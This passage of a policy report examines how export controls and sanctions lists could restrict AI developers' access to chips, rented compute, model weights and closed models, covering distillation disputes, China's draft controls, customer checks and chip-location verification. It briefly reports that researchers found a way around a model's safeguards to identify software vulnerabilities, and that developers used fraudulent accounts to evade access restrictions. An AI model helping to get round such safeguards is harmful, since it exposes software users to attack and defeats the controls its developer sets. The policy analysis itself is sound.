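All these manoeuvres change a firm's records more easily than its physical assets. A cluster large enough to train a frontier model draws roughly as much power as 35,000 American homes. Its owner can quickly rename it but cannot move the building or the power line. An enforcer who tracks large sites can therefore follow a data centre through several changes of owner. BIS already lists some addresses in their own right, mostly ones where many suspect companies are registered, and it could also list the addresses of data centres.

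Raising money also leaves records. The Houthi leaders could live on cash and local taxes, but a frontier developer needs billions of dollars from investors, who usually want audited accounts. When Zhipu sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, it had to publish its finances and name its main shareholders. BIS had put Zhipu on the Entity List a year earlier, but that had not cut it off from capital.

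Audited accounts could also help identify companies that cut their stake in a business to 49% but keep control of it. International accounting standards require a parent company to include in its accounts every business it controls, even if it does so by contract and holds few or no shares. A listed company that kept control after selling down to 49% would therefore have to disclose this to its investors, or hide it from its auditors as well as from BIS. The method does not work against private companies that publish no accounts, or against owners willing to lie to their auditors.

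A firm is also limited in what it can move to a separate company without losing it. Saleh could put his shares in his son's name because he trusted his son. A developer that hands its engineers and chips to a company it doesn't control has given up what the government wanted to deny it. If it keeps control, instructions, money, data and staff have to keep passing between the two companies, and any of these can reveal the connection.

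However, someone has to find those records in time. BIS took two years to list Inspur's subsidiaries and more than five to list Nettrix. An AI developer can train several generations of models in two years, so a delay that long matters more here than it does for a warlord's bank account, which will still be there.

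## What a listing can withhold when the asset is a set of model weights

A listing that comes two years late can still freeze what is left in a bank account or stop the next shipment of chips, but it cannot retrieve a copy of a model's weights, which the holder can keep running and copying. American export controls have focused on chips. BIS created one general control on weights, never enforced it and withdrew it after 22 months. As a result, access to the best models now depends largely on whom their developers accept as customers.

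### Money, computing time and copies

Money has only one holder at a time. When Ali Abdullah Saleh's son moved $33 million out of three family companies, the companies no longer had it. Large sums also usually sit in a bank that some government can order to freeze them. Governments that act late may freeze only a fraction of a person's assets (by 2018 they had frozen 16% of Saleh's traced assets), but the owner loses the use of that fraction.

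A cloud provider supplies computing time by the hour and keeps the chips. If a government lists a customer, the provider can end the service the same day without having to find or seize anything. But the customer keeps whatever it has already made, so a developer that rented 32,000 chips for three months and downloaded the finished weights loses only its next training run.

A connection that carries one gigabit a second can transfer a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, in a little over two hours. The developer keeps its copy, and the recipient can send the file to someone else the next day.

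| | Frozen money | Rented compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | One holder at a time | The provider's current customers | Everyone with a copy |
| What a listing stops | Withdrawals and new payments | Further use | Further lawful transfers |
| What the target keeps | Money that nobody has found | Models it has already trained | Every copy it already has |
| Who can enforce a late listing | Any bank that holds the money | The provider | Nobody, short of seizing every copy |

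If a government lists a foreign laboratory before the laboratory has a model's weights, the developer needs a licence to send them. But a listing restrains only people who obey the law, not hackers or disloyal employees who would steal the weights, so the developer's computer security probably protects them better than any list. Once the laboratory has a copy, a listing can stop Americans from supplying improvements or more chips, but the laboratory can keep using and sharing the model.

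A listing made after a model's weights are stolen can still have some value, because the stolen copy goes out of date as the developer trains better models. The thief also needs chips to run the model, and many more to serve a large number of users. A government can therefore try to protect the next model and limit how widely the thief can use the stolen one.

### The rise and end of classification 4E091

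In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips to most of the world. It also gave the weights of the most advanced AI models their own export classification number, 4E091. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, exporters needed a licence to send such weights abroad, re-export them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within one.

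The classification covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only those trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained. There was a second condition. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that 4E091 did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The threshold was therefore the larger of two numbers:

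threshold = max(10^26, operations used to train the most advanced published model)

If a developer had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would no longer have covered closed models trained with fewer. BIS thus avoided restricting weights that were no better than those anyone could download. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer with better methods could build a more capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

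BIS also tried to cover models made in other countries. A note in the National Law Review quotes the test, which treated a foreign data centre full of American-controlled chips as a kind of factory and the weights as its product. BIS warned cloud providers in the United States that if they trained a covered model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and handed over the weights, they should consider whether the weights would end up abroad. The rule text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* refers to customers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in certain destinations, much as the later remote access rule did.

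Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The classification stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. BIS deleted it on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that tightened control over rented chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some parts of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced computing products. BIS evidently still wanted to control the chips, but it no longer had a general control on the model weights developers produce with them.

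### What the law still forbids

American developers can now send unpublished weights to most foreign customers without a licence. The remaining limits mostly depend on who the recipient is and where they are. Developers usually need a licence to send weights to a company on the Entity List or to military-intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia. A few countries, including Iran and Cuba, are under much broader embargoes.

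The government has thus fallen back on a list of names to control the transfer of weights to China. An unlisted Chinese company can receive weights that it could not legally train on a large cluster of rented American chips. While the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiary can receive them too, unless the sender knows that the parent will get them. This gap has probably had little practical effect so far, because the leading American developers earn their money from closed models and do not want to give the weights to a competitor.

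American export rules do not apply to most technology that its owner has published. Under the Entity List, a developer that posts its weights on a public website for anyone to download free is not exporting them to a listed party.

### Models that anyone can download

A sanctions list cannot keep published weights from the people it names, because nobody checks who downloads a free file. If the developer later takes the file down, people who already have it can post it elsewhere.

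The developer may itself be listed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on the research group's index of hacking and other cyber capabilities. Its maker, Z.ai, formerly known as Zhipu, is listed. That listing does not stop other listed organisations from downloading Z.ai's models.

The better closed weights are than open ones, the more a government can still achieve by denying access to them. Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into a single capability score, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference in score was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

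The lag is longer in cyber capabilities. Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, and Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

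A laboratory that only wants to run a good model therefore loses roughly four to eight months when American developers deny it their best one. That lag could matter a great deal in a race to find software flaws before the other side repairs them, but it matters much less to an institute that wants help with ordinary engineering. Open weights also attract people with bad intentions, since anyone who has the file can remove the developer's safeguards.

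### Use without possession

Most closed models are available only through an interface. The customer sends a request, and the developer's servers run the model and return the answer. Because the weights never leave the servers, the developer can cut off a customer at any time, as a cloud provider can. That is a good reason to prefer this arrangement for keeping a model away from listed parties, provided the developer knows who its customers are.

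Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, already barred customers in China and some other places, but companies from those places kept using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that the Chinese government can compel such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that the companies might use Claude's answers to train competing models.

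Anthropic's ownership threshold is slightly looser than the Affiliates Rule's, which starts at exactly 50%, but its reference to control lets the company refuse a 50-50 joint venture. Anthropic can use vague wording because it applies the test only to its own customers and mainly risks losing business. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the policy the first public ban of its kind by a major American AI company and said it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions. A customer that Anthropic turns away has no Ombudsperson to petition, though it can try another developer.

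The US government then showed that it could close an interface quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities. The government considered this a grave risk, while Anthropic said that weaker models already on the market could do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody.

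Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew all the controls. Access to a closed model was cut off within hours and restored within three weeks, which would have been impossible with published weights. But a nationality test was useless for a company that did not know its users' nationality, and the people who lost access were mostly ordinary customers, including Americans.

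The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter treated remote use as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier advice, and that one customer sued to overturn it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights themselves the cleanest fit for export law. However, a control on the weights alone would have affected foreign engineers at Anthropic, some of whom might have been needed to fix the fault, rather than ordinary users, who reach the model through an interface.

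### Learning from a rival's answers

An interface protects the weights, but customers can train another model on the answers they receive. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The new model has different weights but imitates the original in whatever the questions covered, and the company training it still needs chips.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said they had held more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a single account need not have looked suspicious. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had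 found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

In June, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had extracted 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

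Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the June accusation. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and described the complaint as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

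China's commerce ministry was blunter, saying in September that the American claims were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, learn from one another's models in this way. It promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Two months earlier, Beijing had accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

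The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge that someone opened thousands of accounts under false pretences. That charge rests mainly on account records held by the American developers, who have a commercial interest in discrediting cheaper rivals. The agencies' advisory adds some support, though the agencies may have relied on the same records. The accusations also do not establish how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole.

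If the accusations are right, the false accounts did for these developers what S. Layola Flemming did for the owners of PLC Investments in Liberia, and accounts are easier to replace than a board chairman. Anthropic can close all 24,000 accounts on the day it finds them, but it cannot take back the answers it gave in 16 million exchanges. A ban on access therefore does little good unless the provider spots false customers early.

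### China's draft controls

China has begun to write export controls for models too. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The catalogue names technologies rather than customers, and the commerce ministry said the revision was not directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

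China would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies outright. For AI, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Few commercial chatbots are likely to fall under the bans, so the restricted categories matter more to ordinary developers.

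The draft makes possession the main test. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that it covers a company that installs a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad, but excludes access through interfaces, websites and apps. Alibaba could run such a model in Hangzhou and sell its answers to a customer in Brazil without a licence. It would need one to copy the model to a data centre in São Paulo, although Chinese companies that operate their own computing centres overseas would get a simplified procedure. The Commerce Department treated remote use as an export in its June letter. China's ministries have chosen a narrower rule, which would let their developers keep selling abroad while officials control the copying of model files, which is irreversible.

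Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, which is sensible because China could not recall it. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. It seems a developer could therefore need permission before first publishing a model that contains restricted technology, though the final wording may change. The public could comment until 15 November, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out.

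Chinese officials may go further. Reuters reported in July that they had discussed limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, the gap between open and closed models would probably widen, and an American refusal would hurt its targets more than it does now. Listed laboratories in China could presumably still use Chinese models, but those in Russia or Iran would lose their best free substitute for American ones.

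## Choices in designing a list of AI developers, cloud providers and individuals

A listing can do little about model weights that anyone can download, but it can affect access to new chips, rented computing and closed models, as well as the careers of people who build AI systems. A government designing such a list has to decide whom to name, who will check customers, what should lead to a refusal and which body makes the final decision. Each choice blocks some ways to evade the list but leaves others open, and most choices burden people who have done nothing wrong.

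### Naming developers and cloud providers

The simplest choice is to list the developer. This stops it from buying chips in its own name, at some cost to its former suppliers, but a new name can be enough to get past a careless seller. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes a Californian company that changed its name after the United States blacklisted its Chinese parent. Even if BIS revived the Affiliates Rule, it would not cover that company, because the rule's ownership test applies only to foreign firms.

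Listing a cloud provider stops a developer from using it to rent chips that the developer is barred from buying. A provider that may lose its own supply of chips has a strong reason to drop the customer that put it at risk. But its other customers, which may include banks and hospitals, suffer as its hardware ages. Governments that want a data centre industry will object on their behalf.

In the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose temporary export prohibitions on foreigners involved in evasion, as well as add them to the Entity List. A temporary prohibition is milder than a listing, because a provider that misses a few months of deliveries can resume them by dropping one customer, and its other customers will hardly notice. It therefore seems a better first step, except against a provider that exists mainly to serve listed developers.

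### What a listing could deny a person

American law already allows the government to list individuals, with very different effects depending on the list. If BIS put a researcher on the Entity List, suppliers would need a licence to send him chips, unpublished weights or other controlled technology. He could keep his bank account and his job. He might even keep his account with an American chatbot, because BIS has long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export if he cannot download it, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. (The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 took the opposite view.)

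BIS also keeps a Denied Persons List, mostly of people and companies that have broken export rules. They are barred from any transaction involving goods covered by those rules, usually for a fixed number of years.

The Treasury's main sanctions list is much harsher. It freezes a person's assets under American control and bars Americans from almost all business with him, so an American cloud company would have to close his account and an American employer could not pay him. The freeze also covers any company in which he owns at least half the shares. It does not cover a company that he only manages, although the Treasury warns Americans not to enter into contracts that he signs. A founder could therefore give up his shares, let a deputy sign the contracts and keep running the business.

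Listing a researcher by name would help suppliers recognise companies he later starts. Closing his personal accounts would achieve little, since he can borrow a colleague's. New companies have to tell investors who is in charge, and a provider that checks a customer's directors could recognise a listed founder on the day his company opens. BIS took more than five years to list Nettrix, a server maker founded by former Sugon executives. If those executives had been listed by name, suppliers could have asked questions about the company at once.

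Listing a laboratory's engineers is also unfair, because the listing follows them when they change jobs. An engineer who left for a Canadian university would still be listed for work done at the laboratory. If the aim is to constrain the laboratory, this is bad policy too, because its best people have less reason to leave. An American rule of October 2022 handled this better. It barred US citizens and residents from supporting certain advanced chip plants in China without a licence, and it did not have to name anyone. The people affected knew how to comply, and many of them resigned.

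A government could limit the damage by naming only people who own or direct a listed developer, or who knowingly act as a front for one. It could then remove anyone who had left, unless it had evidence that they still worked for the developer. Such a list would leave out most of the engineers, although they have much of the knowledge that worries the government.

### Customer checks and the experience of banks

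In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would have had to find out who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. They would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have banned accounts for particular people or countries.

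The reporting duty was based on an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an older order from his first term, but the department does not appear to have finalized the proposal.

Other rules have introduced customer checks. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) that lets certain chips go to China requires the buyer to have "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. Under the remote access rule, data centres abroad must check whether customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from China or the other countries it covers. The 2024 proposal would have required a Chinese developer renting chips in Virginia to identify itself, which neither rule does. Cloud companies objected to that proposal because of its cost and the loss of privacy, and because foreign customers could move to providers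 with no such duty.

Banks and credit bureaus have checked customers against sanctions lists for decades, and they still confuse people who share a name. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report marked him as a possible match for someone on the Treasury's list. The credit bureau, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. His lawsuit reached the Supreme Court and covered 8,185 people with similar alerts on their files. Matching by name alone would work even worse for a list of Chinese researchers, since nearly 300,000 people in China are called Zhang Wei.

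Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when very few customers are guilty. Suppose a cloud company has a million business customers, and 20 of them are fronts for listed developers. Its check catches 90% of the fronts and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 18 fronts and about 10,000 lawful customers, which is too many for its staff to interview. If the company instead checks only the 2,000 customers who rent hundreds of chips, and all the fronts are among them, it will flag the same 18 fronts and about 20 others, and its staff can interview them all.

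A company that faces heavy penalties for serving a listed customer, and none for turning away a lawful one, will turn customers away when in doubt. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families, had to go to court to keep its account open longer. Governments could reduce such refusals by protecting providers that follow a set procedure in good faith, and by requiring them to tell rejected customers why. Enforcement officials would probably dislike the second measure because a front company could use the explanation to learn what to change.

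### Names, headquarters, quantity or conduct

Names are the easiest thing to check, but they are also the easiest for a listed company or person to change. A rule based on where a company has its headquarters still applies if the company changes its name, but it misses a team that has moved to another country, as Manus did. China's government and the data centre operators that lose Chinese customers also object to such a rule.

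The amount of computing a customer wants is harder to disguise than its name, since a developer that plans to train a large model must rent many chips. But weather forecasters and drug companies also rent many chips, so a large order is a better reason to ask questions than to refuse. A customer could also split its order among many providers, and nobody would notice unless someone added up their reports. A central register could do this, but it would show the government that kept it every large AI project on rented chips, which few foreign customers would welcome.

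Conduct is the fairest ground for refusal, because a customer can stay off the list by behaving well. Sending weights to a listed laboratory would count, as would opening accounts under false names. Enforcers tend to find out afterwards, but a provider can see some conduct as it happens. Training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while chips used to answer users' questions are busier at some times of day. The provider can often distinguish these uses without reading the customer's data, but it cannot tell who will get the finished model.

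These tests work best together. A large order would prompt a check, and the provider would refuse the customer if it found a forbidden owner, headquarters location or use. Listing names would then matter mainly for people and companies that had already tried to deceive a supplier.

### Checking where the chips are

Smuggling is a different problem, because chips may be moved after the seller has properly checked the buyer. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from that July, would accept regular audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, or signals between the chips and a trusted server in a known place.

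The signals work because nothing travels faster than light. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 200 kilometres away:

200 km per millisecond × 2 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 200 km

A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting the key and letting another machine answer.

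In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

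Nvidia has since weakened the association's objection. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it had introduced in 2025 to let customers prove where their chips are. The tool's records are used in BIS audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, while Megaspeed alone is thought to have bought 136,000. It is not yet clear how well the tool works against an owner who tampers with it.

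Tracking could also drive customers away. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shut-off functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had them. Foster wants to go further and require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with the chip verifying the licence before it could connect. A government could then disable smuggled chips, which no listing can do today. But foreign buyers would have to trust Washington not to switch off their chips in a trade dispute, and trust whoever held the keys to keep them from hackers.

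The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (*Chip Security Act*). In June its sponsor offered an amendment that begins with an official study of which mechanisms could show that someone had "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip (Huizenga, 2026). The word "accessed" suggests that the sponsor is concerned with remote users as well as smugglers, but a location signal cannot identify remote users.

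*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by July the bill was one of three on chip exports that senators expected to add to the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the plan needed. One of the other two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

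Chip tracking was close to becoming law in early December, but it could change or be dropped because Congress still had to publish and pass the defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an AI safety advocacy group, who put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65%.

### Who should have the last word

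A Security Council list would have the widest reach, because every UN member state would have to enforce it. Malaysia, for example, would have to apply it to data centres in Johor. But China or the United States could veto the whole regime, and even if it were adopted, any Council member could hold up a single name for years, as China did with Masood Azhar's.

The Council could still deal with users whom all its permanent members fear, such as terrorists who want help making a biological weapon, and it would not have to name them. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups without listing them. A similar duty for AI would avoid disputes over names, but each government would decide for itself whom the duty covered.

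A group of supplier states could act without China. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and a Taiwanese company makes them using machines from the Netherlands and Japan. These few governments can withhold the chips without help from others, so their list would be almost as effective for chips as one with more members. It would be less effective at denying access to model weights, since Chinese developers publish the weights of good models.

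Western governments ran a group of this kind, known as CoCom, against the Soviet bloc from about 1950 to 1994. Its best-known failure came in the 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. Both companies broke CoCom's rules by misdescribing the equipment to their own governments. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia, so it is poorly suited to maintaining a contested list. A new group could decide by majority vote if each member were willing to let the others restrict sales by its companies.

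The United States can act faster alone, but it can also trade its rules away in a week, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. Companies can act even faster, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed it. But a supplier loses money on every customer it refuses, and its managers may have personal reasons to favour a particular customer. Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to both the board and Jensen Huang, whose relationship with a Megaspeed executive helped cause the scandal. Competing suppliers that agreed to refuse the same customer could also face antitrust claims.

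Nvidia seems not to want the whole responsibility. Stanciuc reports that the company wants Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many. For chips, a supplier group with majority voting looks like the best of these options. Companies would be free to suspend a suspicious order while officials decide. China would object to any version it could not veto, and could respond with its own controls on rare earths.

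### Reasons, expiry dates and review

A list that names people or companies should give reasons specific enough for them to rebut. The Kadi judgments forced the UN to give more specific reasons, but BIS still only has to cite a "significant risk". Officials worry that detailed reasons could expose informants and intercepted messages. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine the secret evidence, as the Ombudsperson sometimes can. The reviewer's recommendation should stand unless a majority of the listing body rejects it.

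Expiry dates are useful because the facts change quickly. After two years, a developer may have new owners, different staff and a different product. But if renewal requires unanimity, an expiry date can give more power to a government that wants to protect someone on the list. The European Union has to renew its sanctions on listed Russians every six months by unanimous vote, and in March 2025 Hungary agreed only after the others had taken several people off the list. Renewal by majority would prevent a single government from doing this. Renewals are also a lot of work, since a list of 3,000 names with two-year terms would require almost 30 decisions a week.

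The evidence required to list a person or company could depend on how long the listing lasts. BIS can already issue temporary denial orders, which last 180 days and can be renewed, when it believes a violation is imminent. A government could list a suspected front company for a few months on limited evidence, before the company has time to stock up, and then need stronger evidence to extend the listing. Listings should be shorter for people than for companies, because owners can sell or close a listed company, while a listed person has no similar way to restart a career.

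### An invented case

Suppose Kestrel, an AI laboratory in Hangzhou, is on the Entity List. Two of its founders and ten engineers resign, move to Singapore and start a company called Wren, with money from investors who have no known link to Kestrel. Wren asks to rent 2,000 H100 chips from Heron, an unlisted data centre company in Johor. The chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 31.6 million, more than two and a half times the threshold in the remote access rule. In three months they could perform roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of a training run of 10^26 operations.

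Wren may be an honest start-up whose founders wanted to get away from Kestrel, or Kestrel may be secretly paying for it and expecting to receive the finished weights.

| Measure | If Wren is honest | If Wren is a front |
|---|---|---|
| Listing Kestrel by name | Wren gets the chips | Wren gets the chips |
| Ownership test | Wren gets the chips | Wren gets the chips if others hold the shares for Kestrel |
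| Headquarters test | Wren gets the chips | Heron needs a licence if it knows whom the work is for |
| Listing Kestrel's founders | Heron refuses | Heron refuses |
| Questions about every large order | Delay, then service | Refusal if Heron finds the link |
| Chip location check | Wren passes | Wren passes |
| Listing Heron | Wren may lose its supplier | Wren may lose its supplier, and look for another |

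Most of the measures treat the two versions of Wren alike. The remote access rule distinguishes them because it covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a company headquartered in China. If Heron knows that Wren is training a model for Kestrel, the Singapore address does not matter, but it is difficult for Heron to find this out.

Heron could first ask Wren who owns and runs it, where its money comes from and what it plans to train. It would learn that the founders recently left a listed laboratory, which is a reason to investigate but not to refuse. While officials looked into the investors, Heron could rent Wren 700 chips, below the threshold, for up to 60 days. This limit would badly slow an honest start-up, and some would run out of money, so officials should have to decide within the 60 days or let the full order go ahead.

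Heron could also require Wren to keep its weights on Heron's servers until the investigation ended. Heron would have to set this condition before training finished, since Wren could copy the weights to Hangzhou that same day.

If investigators traced the money to Kestrel, the government could list Wren and the two founders for a year and give its reasons. The ten engineers, who may not have known who was paying them, would stay off the list. If investigators found nothing, Wren would get its 2,000 chips, and officials could give it a certificate so that it wouldn't face the same questions from the next provider.

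They could still be wrong. Kestrel might have paid in cash or promised the founders their old jobs back. Even honest founders could return to Hangzhou two years later with everything they had learned, and no rule about chips or weights would prevent that.
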